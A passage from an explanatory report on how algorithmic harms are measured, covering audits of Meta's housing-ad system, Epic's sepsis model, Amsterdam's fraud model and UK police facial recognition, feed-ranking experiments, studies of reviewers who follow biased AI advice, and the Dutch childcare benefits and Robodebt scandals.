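summed over the groups. If the eligible audience is half men and half women but 60% of the views go to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. The system then raises or lowers bids to bring the two closer. Meta knows users' stated sex and estimates their race from surname and postcode. According to the Justice Department, the variance had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered by the target when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race.

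Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that an outside reviewer confirmed the system met the agreed standards. It also announces a plan to extend the system to job and credit advertisements in the United States.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's system by buying pairs of identical advertisements and labelling one in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Most of the pairs that measured sex had a small variance even without the system. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the advertisements with the system on. This makes the system look somewhat closer to its target than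 it may have been, but the fall in racial skew was too consistent for that choice to explain it.

The system narrowed the gap between groups, but advertisements with it on reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six detailed comparisons, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement, so the narrower gap did not help the disadvantaged group. Dividing the budget equally between groups and running a separate campaign for each reached more people in every group for the same money.

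The system also had much less effect on job and credit advertisements, for which the settlement set no targets. The researchers tested an advertisement for a hair product whose audience was normally 60–65% Black. When they labelled it as housing, the audience was about 43–44% Black, close to their estimate of the Black share of the eligible audience. When they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, the audience was still 55–60% Black.

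Imana and colleagues also criticise the measure itself because it counts views instead of people. If Meta shows an ad for a flat to 60 men once each and to 30 women twice each, each group accounts for 60 views, but twice as many men as women have had a chance to rent the flat.

Complaints about job advertisements have continued in Europe. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook's algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, CNN). France's equality watchdog reached a similar decision later that year, which Meta rejected, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*.

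### A sepsis warning that missed most cases

An algorithm can also hurt people by working badly for everyone. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They could do this without Epic's code because the hospital had the model's scores and the patients' records.

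| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No warning | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Hospital stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising a warning in 18% of hospital stays. Only 12% of the warnings were correct, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, well below the 76% to 83% that Epic reported.

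Wong and colleagues studied one hospital, and a model's accuracy can vary with the patients and how staff record symptoms. Their count also doesn't measure how many patients died or suffered because of a missed warning, since doctors often recognise sepsis without help. The model caught 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, and these patients stood to gain most from it.

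Epic disputed the findings, but in 2022 it released a revised version of the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Later research at Michigan found that the original version's scores looked much more accurate when researchers included those produced after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, by which time a warning is of little use.

In *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) hypothesizes that failures such as the sepsis model's happened partly because hospital staff couldn't evaluate the systems they were using. Better-trained buyers might have asked for local test results, but little independent evidence was available before 2021.

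### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

The city of Amsterdam tried to find the problems with its Smart Check model before launching it. The model was meant to flag welfare applications that needed a closer check for errors or fraud. In the recent childcare benefits affair, the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the city wanted to prove that it could do better. Guo, Geiger and Braun described the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

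The city chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, left nationality and sex out of its inputs, consulted experts and welfare recipients, and tested for bias. But the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. In response, the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others.

A common method weights each case in the training data by the number of such cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose the records contain 500 past investigations of migrants, 300 of which found a problem, and 500 of other people, 200 of which did. The expected numbers are 250 cases with a problem and 250 without in each group. Each migrant's case with a problem gets a weight of 250/300 = 0.83, and each one without a problem gets 250/200 = 1.25. The weights for the other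 group are the reverse. The model then learns from weighted data in which both groups have the same rate of problems.

Reweighting reduced the bias in tests on past cases, and Amsterdam then ran a pilot with new applications. In the pilot, the model was biased in a different way, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at picking out the applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned the project.

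Reweighting can only correct for the pattern in the old cases. If new applicants differ from the people the city investigated in the past, the correction may be too large, too small or aimed at the wrong group. The pilot was also fairly small, so chance may explain part of the reversal. But the city didn't need to find out, because a model that finds no more problems than the city's own staff isn't worth even a modest risk of discrimination. Few governments have tested a system this thoroughly, and fewer have published enough for outsiders to learn from the failure.

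### Searching the UK police database

British police try to identify unknown suspects by comparing a picture, such as a security camera image, with about 19 million custody photographs. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). In December 2025 the government published a test of the software, which is made by the German company Cognitec. The auditors could run the software and choose its settings, and they knew the right answers.

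For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the volunteer. In 3,914 it did not, so any match was wrong.

The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and police can set a threshold below which it returns nothing. Without a threshold, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. With a threshold of 0.9, it produced no wrong matches but found the right person only 91.9% of the time (98% for Asian, 91% for white and 87% for Black volunteers). With a threshold of 0.8, it produced some wrong matches, and their rate varied greatly between these groups.

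| Volunteer searched for | Searches with a wrong match, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Men | 1.5% |
| Women | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The rate for white volunteers amounts to only about one search, so the exact ratio between the groups is unreliable, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Police are already looking for the people in the search pictures, so the people at risk are those in the database who resemble them.

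The Home Office stated that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the threshold police used. At a threshold of 0.9, the figure was only 91.9%, so police must have been using a lower one. Wilding and Boffey explain why in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, but they reversed the order the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the proportion of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

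That fall is much steeper than the laboratory test suggests. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, while security camera pictures often aren't, and poor pictures tend to get lower similarity scores even when the match is correct. Nobody has published how many of the lost matches were correct, so the number of suspects the higher threshold would have missed is unknown.

The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check every match, and that a match alone is not evidence. It also bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia. In the laboratory's test, this algorithm found every correct person and made no false matches in any group across a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Cognitec told Biometric Update for *UK facial recognition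 bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that later versions of its product had greatly reduced the bias. The police database was still running version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9. So the bias had a fairly easy remedy, which the test could have prompted years earlier.

### New York City's audit rule

Researchers, journalists and government departments chose to carry out all of these audits. New York City, by contrast, requires audits of some automated hiring and promotion tools. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use a tool that substantially assists these decisions only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

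The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women to the next stage, the ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. The law requires these figures for sex, race and ethnicity, but not for age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job, since a tool that chose candidates at random would score close to 1.

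For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use the tools it covers, and others may have decided that their tool doesn't "substantially" assist the decision because a recruiter has the last word. The law leaves that judgement to employers, and a company with embarrassing ratios has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the company has nothing to audit or is ignoring the law.

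The city agency in charge has done little to detect non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints and received very few, which is unsurprising because most applicants don't know that software has rejected them.

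### Closed systems and missing records

A court-approved auditor may see very little of the system it audits. With the government's consent, Meta paid a company to check its compliance with the housing settlement. Imana and colleagues report that this reviewer received summary figures from Meta, recalculated the variance and compared the results with the targets. It ran no test advertisements and got no information on costs, so it could not have discovered that the system was reaching fewer people. The Justice Department had said that Meta must provide any information necessary to verify compliance, but a reviewer who checks only the agreed measure does not need to request other information.

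Even the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias in the police database only days before the public did, although its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) describes "regular engagement" with the Home Office and police. The ICO has since recommended that all forces routinely test for bias, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause*. The Home Office and police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, and without that information nobody outside can work out which of the laboratory's error rates applies.

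More access wouldn't help auditors measure harm that nobody has recorded. By November 2025 police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but there is no count of the people officers questioned because of a wrong match. A woman who never sees a job advertisement on Facebook can't complain about missing it, and Facebook has no record of how missing it affected her career.

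The hospital study came closer than most to measuring harm, because it could compare costs with diagnoses and blood tests. But those records also depend on patients seeing a doctor. A sick person who doesn't see one has low costs, few diagnoses and no test results, and a model trained on any of these would probably give her a low score.

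## Randomised experiments on feeds and on people who follow algorithmic advice

An audit can show which posts a feed favours or which applicants a model recommends, but it can't show what people would have thought or done without the algorithm. People who see many angry political posts may have already been angry and chosen to follow accounts that post them. A caseworker who agrees with a high risk score may have found the file suspicious before looking at the score. Researchers can rule out such explanations by randomly assigning people to different feeds or advice. In a large enough sample, the groups start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute later differences between them to what they changed.

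### How a feed ranks posts

Most social media feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. For each post, a model predicts how likely the user is to react in each way. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. In April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of reaction, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

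The weights and probabilities in this example are invented.

| | Weight | Stranger's insult to a politician | Friend's advice on a local walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 1 | 8% | 10% |
| Chance of a reply | 10 | 4% | 0.5% |
| Chance of two minutes' viewing | 5 | 6% | 2% |
| Total score | | 0.78 | 0.25 |

The insult ranks first by a wide margin, even if the user would say she wanted more posts like her friend's and fewer insults. The formula counts a furious reply the same as a grateful one. A company could include users' stated wishes in the score, but it seldom knows them, because few people fill in surveys or press a "do not recommend" button.

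Milli and colleagues tested whether this happens on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each, the first ten from Twitter's engagement ranking and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings typically vary), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Participants liked the engagement-ranked tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the political ones less, by 0.18. They also said these political tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents.

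The researchers then re-sorted each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. But hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement, so a platform with thousands of posts might get a better result.

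### The 2020 election experiments

A rating made just after reading a tweet doesn't show whether a feed changes anyone's opinions. In the largest attempt to find out, Meta and outside academics altered the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed. Users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. Facebook users also saw less uncivil content. Users' political attitudes did not detectably change. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues cut 23,377 users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including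 dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott and colleagues studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and removed political advertisements from the feeds of some of them for six weeks. This had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

Another of the experiments removed reshared posts. According to the science news service Scimex, this reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and reduced people's knowledge of the news, without significantly affecting polarisation. Untrustworthy sources made up about 2.6% of the average feed, so this reduction amounted to less than one post in a hundred.

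Critics later found a problem with the comparison group. Around the start of November 2020, partway through the experiments, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break glass" changes to limit false claims about the election. University College Dublin reports the critics' estimate that these changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%. Users in the comparison group, who kept the normal algorithm, therefore saw less misinformation than usual. The critics, led by Bagchi, warn in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that readers may wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does. Courthouse News reported that the original researchers agreed their results applied only to the algorithm in use at the time, but stood by their overall conclusions. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures.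 The criticism weakens the finding on exposure to misinformation more than the findings on attitudes, though those too came from a comparison with an unusual feed.

The economist Tom Cunningham also objected, in the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, that the experiments were too small and short to test the theory that social media did much to polarise the country. Six weeks of a different ranking changed polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations, far less than the nationwide increase of 1.1. But if an effect of 0.03 built up every six weeks, it would reach 1.1 in under five years, and nobody knows whether such effects build up or fade. Cunningham nevertheless doubts the theory for other reasons.

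The collaboration's newest study, released in July 2026, found that most users rarely saw sources that repeatedly posted falsehoods, and that removing those sources did not measurably change beliefs, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). In the article, a misinformation researcher warns that platforms may use the result to clear themselves. Removing posts that most people hardly ever see can't affect the average user much, and the average effect is a poor guide to the effect on the few who see them constantly.

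### Experiments without the platforms' help

Experiments on a live platform usually need the company's cooperation, which companies rarely give, as Tucker and Allen (2025) point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*. Researchers have since found ways to run experiments without it.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension that rearranged posts on X (formerly Twitter) as each page loaded. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility, such as support for political violence, and the extension treated posts with at least four as hostile (details are in the team's 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). Hostile posts made up about a tenth of the average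 participant's feed. In one experiment the extension pushed them far down the feed for a week, and in another it added more of them.

The researchers asked 1,256 people how warmly they felt towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The uncertainty range for the first estimate is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this effect had worn off by the final survey. Engagement did not measurably change.

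*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. It assigned 9,386 people to one of these or to the normal feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some of the rankings promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and one added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own.

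The alternative rankings had little effect on time spent, which fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. So a less divisive feed would not necessarily drive users away, although participants reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds. The rankings also had no detectable effect on empathy, well-being, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

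The clearest evidence that a company's own algorithm changed opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 X users to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't switch. Those who switched also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and had a less favourable view of Ukraine's president. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off made no significant difference to any of these opinions.

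The accounts people followed may explain this asymmetry. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed and less than half as many posts from news organisations. Some people who tried it began following conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing if they switched back to the chronological feed. However, the researchers didn't randomise which feed people used at the start. Only 24% had chosen the chronological feed, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the survey didn't measure.

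An experiment on whom people follow supports this explanation. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports that young Americans' policy views moved to the left when they were given incentives to follow progressive-minded video creators. The conservative tilt on X was not entirely new. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes Twitter's own earlier experiment on about two million users, in which the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones.

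### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Stray and colleagues found a reduction of 0.027 standard deviations, which is within the limit of 0.03 that Cunningham derived from the Facebook experiments. Both sets of results fit a very small effect on polarisation, even though one team reported an effect and the other reported none.

The experiments also measured different outcomes. Gauthier and colleagues, much like the researchers who studied Facebook, found no change in party loyalty or in dislike of the other party. They did find changes in opinions about current events, which people probably revise more easily than their feelings about parties. Milli and colleagues asked people about their feelings immediately after each tweet, when an effect should be strongest.

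Platforms and treatments differ too. About half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, whereas political news was a small fraction of what people saw on Facebook. A chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and the effects of these changes could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only people's exposure to hostile posts, which they cut by 91% in their first experiment.

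None of these experiments shows what would happen if a platform changed the ranking for everybody. Politicians and other writers might post fewer insults if insults no longer brought them readers. Stray and colleagues expect this change in behaviour to make the effect larger, which is plausible, but an experiment on a few thousand scattered users can't test it.

### Choosing candidates with a biased assistant

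Many organisations that use algorithms to advise officials or managers rely on a human reviewer to correct the advice. In one survey, about 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). European law relies on the same safeguard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the right to human intervention in automated decisions and the AI Act's requirement for human oversight.

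In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well reviewers resist biased advice. They recruited 528 people online to choose applicants for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each participant saw five CVs at a time and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were men with equally good CVs, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him, so every remaining selection had either two white candidates and one other, or the reverse.

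The participants made their first choices without advice. In the next three rounds, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had in fact written them to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias either matched the bias the researchers had measured in real models or reversed it. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants who mostly chose white candidates |
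|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preferences almost exactly. They resisted severe bias only slightly. Even people who rated the advice as poor often followed it. Those who called the advice unimportant mostly didn't follow it when it was severely biased in line with familiar stereotypes, such as favouring white men for well-paid jobs. When the bias went against these stereotypes, their choices shifted by 49 percentage points. Perhaps they could recognise only the kind of bias they had heard about.

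Taking an implicit association test first, which measures unconscious associations by timing how quickly people sort words and pictures, seemed to reduce participants' bias, but the evidence is weaker than the university's article suggests. The article reports a 13% drop, yet none of the paper's direct comparisons between the two task orders was statistically significant. Removing the bias from the recommendations worked much better, and participants given neutral advice chose white and other candidates about equally often.

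The experiment may exaggerate how readily a professional recruiter would follow biased advice. Most participants had little or no experience of hiring, and they picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, so some weren't reading carefully. The other four candidates were equally good, so following the advice didn't mean choosing a worse one. But when candidates are equally good, this kind of bias is hard for a reviewer to catch, because each choice looks reasonable by itself and the pattern appears only across many decisions.

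### When reviewers catch errors

Reviewers sometimes improve on an algorithm. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied recruiters who received AI recommendations and, unlike the participants in the Washington experiment, could also search for candidates themselves. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on the paper's measure of gender balance, where a higher score is fairer. The candidates recruiters selected from those recommendations scored 0.791, and those they found by searching without the recommendations scored 0.813. The most balanced selections came from searches recruiters made after looking at the recommendations.

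*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined a task with right and wrong answers. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but someone should first check the creditor's paperwork. Reviewers working alone were right 78% of the time about the date of the debtor's last payment and whether the claim was too old. The AI alone was right 88% of the time, and reviewers with its help were right 87% of the time.

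AI help made reviewers more accurate on all seven checks in the study, but on six of them the AI alone was slightly more accurate than the assisted reviewers. The exception was checking whether the creditor's request matched the original complaint, where assisted reviewers were 93% accurate, compared with 90% for unassisted reviewers and 91% for the AI alone. Assisted reviewers also showed a small tendency to accept the AI's mistakes in cases that unassisted reviewers got right.

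Other experiments found larger problems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes one in which seeing a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. It also cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. Real officials may behave differently over time. Stevenson (2018) found that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits.

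In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked an AI's suggestions made fewer corrections when each one took extra effort. An employer that requires a written explanation only when recruiters disagree with its software could therefore discourage them from correcting it. In the same study, participants' attitudes to AI predicted their success better than their demographics did.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for relying on such tasks or on purely conceptual arguments, and for rarely studying what reviewers do at work.

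### Keeping a human in the decision

These experiments don't support removing people from decisions. A reviewer can hear an applicant's explanation, notice a fact that the model lacks and take responsibility for the result. But an organisation can't assume that a reviewer will remove a model's bias, and how often reviewers overrule the model is a poor measure of their value. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 40 of those errors but also overrules 5% of the 900 correct results, which adds 45 new errors. The reviewer has overruled the model 85 times, and total errors have risen from 100 to 105.

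To find out whether human review helps, an organisation has to compare the model alone, people alone and the two together on cases with known answers. It also needs to compare the errors for each group of people affected by the decisions, since a reviewer could reduce total errors while leaving a bias in place. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the model's recommendation might make them less likely to copy it, though none of these experiments tested that.

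*Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines how public services check AI, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If an employer's software forwards only its top fifty applicants to a recruiter, the recruiter may reject some whom it overrated, but will never see a good candidate whom it ranked fifty-first.

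## Inquiries, court cases and incident counts

Inquiries and lawsuits start with someone who has already suffered harm and work backwards to the cause, whereas an experiment measures an average effect on people who agreed to take part. Investigators can often compel officials to testify and companies to hand over records, so they may learn things that no outside auditor could. But they choose cases because something went badly wrong, so even a thorough investigation reveals little about how often similar systems harm people. Many lawsuits also end before anyone has decided the facts.

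### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high-income families to 96% for some low-income families. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so parents sometimes have to return money. About 583,000 households received the benefit when Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated the scheme.

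In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, began using a model to select applications for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. The model learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. It calculated each application's risk score by adding up points for several dozen risk factors. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who got no explanation of the score. The tax authority also suspended payments to the selected parents straight away.

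One risk factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the model used this factor from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and the data protection authority found the practice discriminatory. The authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of applicants' dual nationality, which it called "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. A separate, larger fine of €3.7 million was for a blacklist of 270,000 people whom the tax office suspected of fraud, according to the Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

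The government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account didn't make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this, and the government's claim does seem wrong. If being foreign adds points to a score, the score depends on nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike. In a letter to the Dutch House of Representatives, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the state secretary for finance recalled endorsing the authority's conclusions.

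Officials also singled out nationalities without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

The consequences for parents depended on rules unrelated to machine learning. Under the "all or nothing" approach, a family could lose its benefit for the whole year because of a small mistake. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), a set of answers from a later inquiry, lists errors that led to full repayment, including a wrong date of birth, a missing signature and a mistake in the hourly rate.

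Suppose a parent has childcare costs of €12,500 a year. She receives 96% of this, or €12,000, and must pay the other €500 herself, but can prove that she paid only €400. The tax authority then demands back the full €12,000. If an official labels her a fraudster, she is automatically assumed to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence, because she owes more than €3,000. She can't get a repayment plan suited to her income and has to pay €500 a month for two years. If she can't pay, the authority may seize her car or force the sale of her home.

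The tax authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a childcare agency that was under suspicion, sometimes before investigating any of them individually. It had received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that amount every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on legislation, recommended a clause allowing exceptions for hardship, but the cabinet rejected it. The courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

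The model therefore helped determine which families officials checked, and the repayment rules determined how much those families could owe. Under proportionate rules, a biased model would still have subjected foreign parents to more delays and demands for documents, but they would not have owed €12,000 over a missing €100. If the model had been fair but the rules unchanged, families would still have faced ruin, though fewer of them might have been foreign. To measure the model's share of the harm more exactly, investigators would have to count the families it selected and compare them with those officials found in other ways.

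The 2020 inquiry couldn't settle this because its terms of reference excluded risk profiles and the use of nationality. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the Tweede Kamer's report from a second inquiry, first concludes that wrong choices in designing, introducing, applying and amending the law laid the basis for much of the misery. The second inquiry didn't investigate whether officials had used nationality intending to treat people differently.

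The affair brought down the Dutch cabinet in January 2021, and the government promised victims at least €30,000 each. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports the newspaper NRC's finding that the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, which would have cost at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for the actual victims. The ministry isn't asking the wrongly compensated parents to repay the money.

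By 2026 the government had completed nearly all its full assessments and opened a new way to claim further damages, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). But a foundation that handles many of these claims was settling about 300 a month in September and needed to reach at least 675 a month to finish by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In October the government expected to miss that deadline, and a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). Some affected families had also lost custody of their children. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that a promised review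 of all these cases is not going ahead for now.

### Robodebt and the averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. From 2015 the welfare agency compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, a computer spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, or over the employment period the employer had given.

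This goes wrong because Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight. Suppose, with simplified rules, that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A man is out of work for the first half of the year and receives the full benefit. He then finds a job that pays $1,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. He earns $13,000 over the year, an average of $500 a fortnight.

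| | 13 fortnights on benefit | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $260 | Not claimed |

With an averaged income of $500, his benefit would be 500 − 0.6 × (500 − 100) = $260. The computer therefore calculates that he was overpaid $240 in each of 13 fortnights and owes $3,120. He reported his income correctly and owes nothing, but the averaging counted half of his later wages as income in months when he had none.

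The agency sent people letters asking them to confirm or correct their income, sometimes from several years earlier, and many no longer had their payslips. If they didn't prove the figures wrong, the agency treated the debt as real and could pass it to debt collectors or take it out of a tax refund. Staff had used averaging before Robodebt, but Robodebt removed much of the human checking.

In 2019 the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid in a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the government conceded that the debt had no proper basis. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard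 from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

The formula itself produced the false debts, so the algorithm contributed more directly to the harm than the Dutch model did. Yet anyone could have found the flaw by checking the calculation by hand. The royal commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way would be unlawful unless the legislation changed. Officials went ahead anyway and left recipients to disprove the results.

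### The Uber crash in Tempe and Waymo's record

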